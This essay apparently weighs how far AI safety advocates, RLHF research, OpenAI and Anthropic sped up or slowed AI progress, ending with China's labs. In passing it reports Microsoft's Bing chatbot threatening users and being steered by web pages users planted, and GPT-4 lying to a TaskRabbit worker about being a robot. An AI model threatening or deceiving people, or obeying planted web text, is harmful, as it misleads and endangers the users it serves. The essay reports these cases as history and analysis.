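Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their version of training programs on human judgments in June 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and asked which looked more like a backflip, and the figure learned from the answers to do one. Their programs also learned to play Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of what the programs did. Academic researchers had trained programs on human ratings since at least 2008, though on simpler tasks.

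In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw RLHF as a first step. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail for very powerful systems and wanted to work on harder versions, in which AI would help the human evaluators. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human feedback would cost too much, so he set out to show that it was practical.

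Training language models on human feedback took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype with a recurrent network in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and Filan (2021) says he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Some of its members then started applying the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT in early 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

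On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anybody could talk to a model trained this way. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January, and they could not recall a consumer app that had grown faster.

Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computing power and train one giant model. The company's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them into declaring a "code red". Google then merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and the combined laboratory built the Gemini family of models. Meta's leaders also showed little interest after GPT-3, but Mark Zuckerberg changed course after ChatGPT.

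### Days or months

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. A 0.3% speedup over four years comes to about four days, which fits his estimate that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He called these self-assessments wild guesses.

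Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought this badly understated the importance of RLHF. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, then found that Habryka was counting everything large companies spent on AI internally, which totaled $200–500 billion in 2023. By that definition, ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept.

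They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Christiano thought a 2–5% increase would bring it forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought a dollar that ChatGPT drew in mattered three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it went to people trying to build AGI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

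Christiano had a more general objection to large estimates like this one. People could argue equally well that GPT-3, good graphics processors, Google's early reluctance or the existence of OpenAI had a similarly large effect, and together these effects would explain far more investment than there was. He later conceded that this constraint is less strict than it sounds, because the squares of independent effects add up. If AI investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, 100 independent causes could each have had a $10 billion effect, since 100 × 10² = 100².

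GPT-4's release date provides a rough check on both estimates. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had a large impact because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that GPT-4 would have made this obvious anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 weeks before GPT-4, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the rush of investment forward by at most about 15 weeks. For this to bring AGI 16 weeks closer, Habryka's upper figure, each week of earlier investment would have to bring it at least a full week closer. That seems too much, because OpenAI and Google would have continued their research in the meantime. An effect of one to eight weeks is easier to defend, though it could be larger if GPT-4 would have impressed people less without ChatGPT's simple format.

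RLHF was only partly responsible for ChatGPT. Habryka thought it accounted for at least half of the effect, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano thought its share was much smaller.

### Would imitation have been enough?

Their disagreement about RLHF's contribution was mostly about whether supervised training could have produced an equally successful product. In 2022 OpenAI offered programmers two versions of its latest model, one made with supervised training and the other with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, easy access and the underlying model's improvement since GPT-3. But one person who had found conversations with the supervised version unimpressive noticed on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better.

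Habryka thought RLHF mattered most for preventing bad answers. Offensive remarks had ruined earlier chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay, and it is hard to write enough examples to cover everything a model shouldn't say. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to be a test of whether a chatbot could succeed commercially without RLHF. In February 2023 it threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him, even though it used a version of GPT-4. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took its behavior as evidence that a chatbot trained only by imitation was not commercially viable.

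Christiano agreed that Microsoft had probably trained the Bing chatbot badly, but he didn't blame the lack of RLHF. The chatbot often repeated itself, while OpenAI's imitation-trained model and Google's LaMDA, both made without RLHF, did not. Bing could also search the web, and users planted pages to steer it. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, but it kept Bing running and limited the length of conversations. This suggests that a company could have sold a chatbot without RLHF, although the chatbot would have been embarrassing.

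Another developer might also have come up with RLHF. Christiano pointed out that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so his work was poor evidence of what other people would have done. Habryka wanted an example from a team with no connection to safety, and said that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, an offshoot of OpenAI. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Irving had helped to build it, so it isn't the example Habryka wanted either.

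Google's work is better evidence, because its teams had found a substitute for RLHF. In 2021 they trained FLAN to follow written instructions using only supervised examples. Using such methods, a company with no safety researchers could probably have offered a useful assistant by 2023, though it might have been less polite and less reliable. RLHF would probably have followed within a year or two, because the academic groundwork existed and any company selling a chatbot would have wanted to use its customers' ratings.

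### The models behind the safety research

Christiano thought that if safety-minded researchers had done harm, it was mainly by helping to train large language models rather than by working on RLHF.

RLHF had given Amodei's team a reason to train larger language models. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to move beyond simulated backflips to a language model that "humans can give feedback on", and the first GPT was too weak for that. His team worked with Alec Radford to train a series of larger models, ending with GPT-2. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed an improved version to Bill Gates, who had been the main sceptic about Microsoft's investment. He was impressed enough for the deal to go ahead.

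Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that the company would have time to make it safe before less careful rivals caught up. At the usual rate of growth in compute, GPT-3 would have come about two years later.

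Not all of those two years can be attributed to Amodei's insistence. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman was pushing for the biggest possible bet. They might have approved a model of the same size without him, though perhaps some months later. The one-to-two-year delay in reaching GPT-3 in a world without OpenAI already includes whatever Amodei's team contributed, so that contribution shouldn't be added to it.

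Safety researchers also brought the case for scaling language models to a rival lab. Soon after joining DeepMind in October 2019, Irving circulated a memo from his time at OpenAI that argued for it. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. It finished its own model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. DeepMind would have noticed GPT-3 anyway, but having a colleague who was already arguing for scaling probably made it easier to start such a big project.

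### Anthropic's money and its rivals

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. They distrusted Altman's handling of the Microsoft deal and of GPT-3's release, and they wanted more control. They also had reason to hurry, because their own scaling laws implied that frontier models would cost more every year, so a new competitor that waited might never catch up.

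The movement's donors supplied most of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. In April 2022 the company raised another $580 million. About $500 million of that came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. Together, the two rounds raised more than five times what OpenAI's non-profit received in contributions from 2016 to 2020.

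Ordinary investors were funding language models by then, but in smaller amounts. Cohere, a startup co-founded by one of the Transformer's inventors and with no obvious link to the movement, raised $125 million in February 2022, a quarter of what FTX put into Anthropic. Without the movement's donors, Anthropic would probably have started smaller or taken money sooner from a large technology company such as Amazon, which later invested $8 billion.

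In an online discussion in 2023, one critic estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. He thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a serious competitor, and that it then had to answer features such as Anthropic's 100,000-token context window, which let a user submit a whole book. In his view, Google wasn't yet a serious threat, so OpenAI could have relaxed if Anthropic hadn't existed, and each new feature also put pressure on every other company.

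Press reports suggest that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT instead of waiting to launch its features with GPT-4. If fear of Anthropic was the only reason, Anthropic brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by about three and a half months, which is within the critic's range.

But his opponent in the debate doubted that releasing a product some months early makes advanced AI arrive the same number of months early. Companies already in the field before ChatGPT had enough money to work at nearly full speed, so earlier publicity would have changed their research very little. Investors also respond to models' capabilities and revenue, which depend less on the date of one launch. And earlier publicity alerted politicians, which could slow AI down later.

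The critic countered that the effect could be more than three to five months, since earlier investment brings in more talent and hardware, and better AI helps researchers build the next generation. The reply was that most of this would have happened anyway, and moving it all forward by three months shouldn't bring the final result forward by more than that. The critic's range looks more like an upper limit on Anthropic's effect up to mid-2023, and a few weeks seems more plausible.

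### Does Anthropic set the pace now?

By late 2026, Anthropic was one of the two leading developers. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index has recently risen by roughly 15 points a year, so the gap is worth about seven weeks of progress. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Neither model did Epoch AI's own work to the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

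Other rankings differ slightly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering, and it called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

Anthropic may be pulling ahead in speed, even if its models are level with OpenAI's. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the company and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

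| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping Anthropic's researchers. If Anthropic's speed doubled, that means it would have been working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated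 research.

Outsiders can't check the doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Anthropic said it wanted the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If they work as intended, Anthropic's discoveries now do less to speed up its rivals than OpenAI's papers did in 2020.

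The rest of the industry has sped up too. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The cause seems to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models have been improving two to three times as fast as others. OpenAI released the first well-known one in 2024, so Anthropic didn't start this trend.

A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that Anthropic gets more help from AI than OpenAI does, because Anthropic's best internal models are more useful for engineering. A reader doubted this, having found OpenAI's models better at difficult mathematics and algorithms, and Anthropic's Claude better at long routine jobs.

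Anthropic's revenue could also speed up AI progress, because much of it pays for more computing. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. But without Anthropic, many of its customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google, so only part of the money is new to the industry.

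If Anthropic alone had never existed, the most capable public model in November 2026 would still have been about as good as Fable 5.2, provided OpenAI had worked at the same speed. OpenAI might have worked more slowly with one fewer rival. A statement that Anthropic co-founder Clark reproduced, and that the heads of several AI companies supported, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. But Anthropic's founders would have worked elsewhere, and OpenAI would probably have kept some of them. Removing Anthropic alone therefore seems to delay progress by weeks or a few months.

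A world without any of the movement's labs would lack both OpenAI and DeepMind, which now forms half of Google's AI laboratory, so neither could do the work of the other missing labs. The replacements would have to come from Google Brain, Meta, Microsoft or developers outside the United States, all of which took large language models more seriously after seeing what OpenAI had done.

Once AI speeds up research, the same delay also means a larger gap in capability. Suppose the world without these labs was a year behind ours when AI began to speed up research here, and that it sped up in the same way when it reached the same stage. It would still be a year behind, but if research now moved twice as fast, that year would contain two years of progress at the old rate, doubling the gap in capability.

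## Did the warnings draw people into AI or hold AI back?

The movement's ideas reached far more people than its grants did. Anyone who warns that AI could end humanity also implies that AI could become extremely powerful, and some people who heard the warnings went on to build it. Others took the warnings as a reason to delay or withhold what they had built.

### Altman's remark

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable discussed AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

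Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who kept accusing AI companies of endangering everyone. Yudkowsky had written two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, so any influence on Altman must have come through writing or through other people.

The claim about DeepMind has the best support. Yudkowsky did introduce its founders to Peter Thiel, although they might have found money elsewhere. The claim about OpenAI is plausible. Altman's email proposing the project to Elon Musk doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but three months earlier Altman had recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts.

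Some of the interest that Yudkowsky generated had nothing to do with warnings. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres points out that Shane Legg wrote for a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started in 2001. Its stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and it would have existed without the warnings. Jaan Tallinn is a clearer case of a warning that led to investment. Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced him that AGI was dangerous, and he later led Anthropic's first funding round.

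Altman's "more than anyone else" is hard to defend if it refers to AI in general, because Yudkowsky had no influence on AlexNet, Nvidia's chips or the Transformer. It is easier to defend if Altman meant deliberate attempts to build AGI, because very few people were making such attempts in 2010.

### A large share of a small field

In a 2026 online debate, AI safety researchers made a more careful version of Altman's point. One argued that safety-minded people had done only a small part of all work on AI capabilities, but a much larger part of the work done by people who took AGI seriously. Most machine learning researchers did not take AGI seriously, so a newcomer whom the movement had convinced was unusually likely to end up helping an AGI lab. Another participant argued that this understated the movement's role, because it did a very significant share of the whole field's capabilities work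 over the past decade if founding OpenAI and Anthropic counts.

DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who feared AI, which fits the claim that the warnings drew people into the field. But the AI risk movement could account for a large share of the work aimed at AGI without accounting for a large share of progress in deep learning. People with no known tie to the movement developed the Transformer and Google's chatbots. The movement's role matters most for decisions that only a believer in AGI would have made, such as training GPT-3 in 2020.

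The two participants also disagreed about how much new recruits still speed up AI. The first expected the effect to be much smaller from now on, because belief in AGI has become common and the labs no longer depend on the movement for believers. The second replied that many researchers now talk about AGI because it is socially acceptable, but people who think the idea through for themselves still work out what to build next. He cited Anthropic, whose staff took the prospect of self-improving AI more seriously than their rivals did, and which caught up from far behind. Anthropic's rise fits his argument, but the company also had a lot of money and experienced founders.

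### Sending people to the labs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the movement's communities, opens with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on reducing AI risks and takes a job building large language models. The study presents this as close to a real career path, and identifies web forums and career advice as two ways the movement grew.

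The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit close to effective altruism that helps people find careers with large social benefits. Its 2023 guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, also covered jobs outside safety, and listed as one advantage that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk. The version updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), changed this to "some roles". Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more worried about such jobs.

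The updated guide concedes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including those in marketing and product design. It advises against jobs that mainly speed up AI, but still recommends some in safety research, governance and information security. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have taken the job. A company presumably thinks the applicant it chooses is better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that good candidates are scarce.

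If that is right, the recruits made a difference, but nobody has counted them. Suppose that a tenth of the researchers at frontier labs came because of the warnings, and that the labs could have replaced half of them with equally good people. Without the warnings, the labs would have had 5% fewer researchers. Suppose also that progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, because it depends on computing too. On these invented inputs, progress would have been about 2.5% slower, and five years of progress would have taken about seven weeks longer. Doubling the share of recruits roughly doubles the delay, so ordinary recruitment seems to have sped progress up by only weeks or a few months. The movement would have had a larger effect through the few recruits who founded labs or chose what to train.

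The warnings may also have put people off AI. A student who believed that AI might kill everyone could have decided to study something else, and no lab would have a record of that decision.

### The race as an ideology

Some critics think the movement's ideas explain far more than a few careers. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published the best-known argument of this kind, which groups seven overlapping schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism (the wish to enhance humans with technology), belief in a coming singularity, and effective altruism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres trace much of the motive for building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that AI companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates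 the movement to the early 1990s.

In Salon, Torres goes further and calls it plausible that there would be no AGI race without the people who warn of extinction. The evidence is mostly Thiel's party, Tallinn's investments and the founders' own statements. It shows that the movement took part in the race, but doesn't rule out that others would have started one without it. Torres doesn't estimate when they would have done so.

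The Gebru and Torres argument is also about a broader group than the AI risk movement. The group includes Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths. Even if the argument were entirely correct, removing the warnings would not remove the people who share Andreessen's view. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects to treating the group's views as one ideology. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan agrees that the group's members share assumptions, such as that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, but compares this to Republicans and Democrats sharing a belief in elections.

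The wish to build human-level AI is much older than the movement. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who are critical of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal, cite a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and other founders of the field. Vrye Weekblad (2024) dates the term AGI to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Many people had assumed that a machine that could win at chess would be generally intelligent, and when Deep Blue was not, they needed another name for what was missing. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews a book that traces today's hopes and fears through the novelist Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil to the science fiction of the 1930s to 1960s. Hans Moravec's forecasts and the ambitions of Demis Hassabis and Larry Page also predate Yudkowsky's warnings.

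So the founders could have got the idea from many other places, but it had been around for half a century without producing a company like DeepMind. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the revival of interest in AGI to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took up the term. Farrell says the first breakthroughs might never have happened without these visions, much as the sociologist Max Weber thought Calvinists' fear of damnation had helped to start modern capitalism, but immediately adds "Perhaps not." I would apply my reading of the older history to most of the field, but not to the AGI labs, where the warnings probably gave a few ambitious people a reason to act some years sooner.

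### Fear as advertising

Other critics think companies talk about doom because it makes their products sound powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a famous story in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him about being a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire someone there and given it an account and a false name. OpenAI left those instructions out of its published safety report, and the essay suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, makes the same complaint about news reports that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development, when the company's blog post was mostly about AI's growing ability to build other AI.

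The suspicion that warnings are marketing grew in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, published his estimate of the risk of extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the estimate came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or calculated marketing. But Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, left Google to speak about it. And in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, Legg called AI his main worry.

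Sincere warnings can still attract money, so the founders' sincerity doesn't show whether their warnings drew investment into AI. GPT-2 offers a partial test. OpenAI drew worldwide attention in February 2019 by saying the model might be too dangerous to release in full, and Microsoft invested $1 billion five months later. But Microsoft's executives seem to have invested because of Google's progress and a demonstration for Bill Gates, not because of the frightening headlines.

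### What the labs held back

The GPT-2 announcement was also the first prominent case of restraint. OpenAI released the model in four sizes between February and November 2019, watching for misuse after each release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up the AI race. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it then spent more than six months making the model safer.

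| What a lab delayed | Length of delay | Did somebody else fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2 | 9 months, to November 2019 | Yes, two students published a copy in August |
| First Claude | 10 to 12 months, to March 2023 | Yes, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November |
| GPT-4 | 7 months, to March 2023 | No rival did, but OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | About 3 weeks, to August 2025 | Yes, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 |

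Delaying GPT-2's release did almost nothing to slow research. OpenAI had published the method, and by September 2019 Nvidia had trained a model more than five times larger. OpenAI went straight on to GPT-3.

The seven months of testing before GPT-4's release overstate the effect of caution, because any company tests a major product before selling it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* argues that customers would have pushed companies towards some safety work anyway, since they don't want a system that nobody understands. If ordinary testing had taken three months, GPT-4 would have come out in November 2022, the month ChatGPT set off the rush of investment. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to avoid accelerating its competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, but OpenAI didn't wait.

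Had Anthropic released Claude earlier, it might have started the chatbot boom about six months before OpenAI did. If ChatGPT brought AGI one to eight weeks closer by starting the boom 15 weeks early, starting it another 26 weeks earlier would have brought AGI about two to fourteen weeks closer still. Halving that estimate, to allow for the chance that the public would have ignored a chatbot from an unknown company, leaves one to seven weeks.

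In April 2026, Anthropic limited another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's own researchers could still use it. Withholding a release slows progress mainly by reducing revenue and publicity and limiting what rivals can learn, while the lab carries on with its next model.

### Asking everyone to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn signed it, along with thousands of others.

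No major lab announced a pause after the letter. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, whose largest version used more than twice GPT-4's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, four months after signing it. The letter brought the argument to a much larger public, but there is no sign that it delayed any training run.

Much of the movement had never wanted to fight the labs. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He made up the dates, but he assumed that the labs closest to the movement were making superintelligence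 arrive sooner.

Clark reports that by 2026 about 1,337 lab employees, including chief scientists and co-founders, had signed the statement about competitive pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools are meant to allow a slowdown later, and the request has not yet delayed anything.

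### Setting one against the other

Not all of these delays can be subtracted from the speed-up. Without the warnings, Anthropic would probably not have existed, so there would have been no Claude in 2022 to hold back. Withholding it reduced Anthropic's own contribution to the race, but did not make AI progress slower than it would have been without the warnings. The same is true of GPT-2 and GPT-4 to the extent that OpenAI owed its existence to fear of AI.

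The warnings could slow AI, compared with a world without them, only by restraining companies that would have existed anyway. There is little evidence that they did so up to 2023. Google kept its chatbots from the public mainly to protect its reputation, and Microsoft and Meta sped up as soon as ChatGPT succeeded. In those years, the warnings therefore very probably did more to speed AI up than to slow it down, mainly because they helped create OpenAI and only slightly because they drew people into open AI jobs.

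The balance may since have shifted toward holding AI back. Money and status now draw people to AGI without the movement's help, while governments have begun to act on ideas it helped spread. Farrell reports that Biden administration officials restricted chip exports to China mainly because they expected AI to start improving itself soon. Such restrictions can slow developers who never shared the movement's fears, which the labs' own delays could not do.

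## What does China show?

China has the world's second-largest AI industry, and hardly any of the people who built it belonged to the AI risk movement. It is the closest thing we have to a world without AI risk advocacy, so a Chinese lab that kept pace with OpenAI or DeepMind would suggest that progress would have been just as fast without the movement. That inference requires both that the movement was absent from China and that Chinese labs didn't depend on what the movement's labs had done first. The movement was nearly absent, but Chinese labs depended heavily on that earlier work.

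### A small and late movement

Warnings about AI did reach China. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers, opened around 2020. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, held a forum on AI safety at its annual conference, and Sam Altman spoke there by video. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, leading Chinese and Western scientists discussed existential risks from AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

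Most of this came after the main Chinese labs already existed. Baidu set up its first deep learning institute in 2013, BAAI opened in 2018, and researchers from Tsinghua University founded the startup Zhipu in 2019. There is no sign that fear of a catastrophe played a part in any of these decisions. Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, five years after it was founded.

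Chinese researchers also wrote about different dangers. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. The papers or announcements for 12 of them discussed ethics or governance, more than many Western observers had assumed. The usual topics were bias, fake news and the energy used in training.

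The movement's ideas may have influenced individual engineers. *Topology of "China AI"*, by afraw, describes one who leads a project at a large Chinese technology company and spends part of his day debating on LessWrong. But he is a single recent example, and he once studied in California. The premise therefore holds fairly well for the founding of Chinese labs, but less well for what their staff read today.

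### AlphaGo and the national plan

DeepMind influenced China before any Chinese lab trained a large language model. In May 2017, just over a year after its first famous match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Two months later, China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

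Chinese interest in a national AI programme predated DeepMind's AlphaGo matches. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had asked the government for a large state-backed project called "China Brain" in March 2015, a year before the first match. The United States had also published an AI strategy in October 2016. Without AlphaGo, China would probably have adopted a similar plan a year or so later, perhaps with less money and urgency.

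Three state-sponsored laboratories opened soon after the plan: Zhejiang Lab in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in March 2018 and BAAI in November 2018. According to Ding and Xiao, the government had usually funded research through grants, whereas these labs pooled computers, staff and money from universities, companies and the state. That suited large models, which are expensive. Ding and Xiao describe BAAI, a non-profit, as apparently China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI.

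BAAI shows that a government can want AGI without anyone warning it about AGI. BAAI is weaker evidence about timing, because it opened eight years after DeepMind and three years after OpenAI, when people in China had just watched DeepMind win at Go.

### Chasing GPT-3

China's first large language model appeared in December 2020, six months after GPT-3. BAAI and Tsinghua trained it on 64 Nvidia chips for two weeks. It had 2.6 billion weights, more than GPT-2, but used about a third of GPT-2's training compute. Much larger models followed within months.

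| Date | Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | CPM | BAAI, Tsinghua | 2.6 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 | 5.8 × 10²² |
| Oct 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Aug 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua, BAAI, Zhipu | 130 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

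The figures come from Ding and Xiao, with two corrections. They list 4.2 × 10²² operations for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but they also quote an estimate by Baidu's researchers that comes to 3.1 × 10²³. For GLM-130B, they assume 96 chips, but Tsinghua used 96 machines with eight chips each.

PanGu-α came out only 11 months after GPT-3 and had more weights, but Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion word fragments, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. Alibaba also stopped early, training its PLUG model for 35 of a planned 120 days. Ding and Xiao take both cases as signs that developers were short of computing power.

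WuDao 2.0, which BAAI presented in the summer of 2021, also caused more excitement than it deserved. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever, with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. But it was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-weight version.

Chinese developers could copy GPT-3's design, and its release also gave them a reason to compete. OpenAI did not offer the model in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". He compared training large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own.

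### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

ChatGPT started a much bigger rush. The government required companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, and approved the first eight language models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, in August 2023. The total later reached 117, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Alibaba alone put billions of dollars into at least five leading startups while developing its own Qwen models. KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* divides the main developers into large internet companies, computer vision firms, and startups inspired by ChatGPT.

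DeepSeek, which became the best known of them abroad, grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and by 2008 was convinced that it would change the world. He went into finance and in 2015 founded High-Flyer, a fund that used AI to trade. The fund owned about 100 graphics cards that year, 1,000 in 2019 and some 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips after a purchase that began in 2021. High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek in May 2023.

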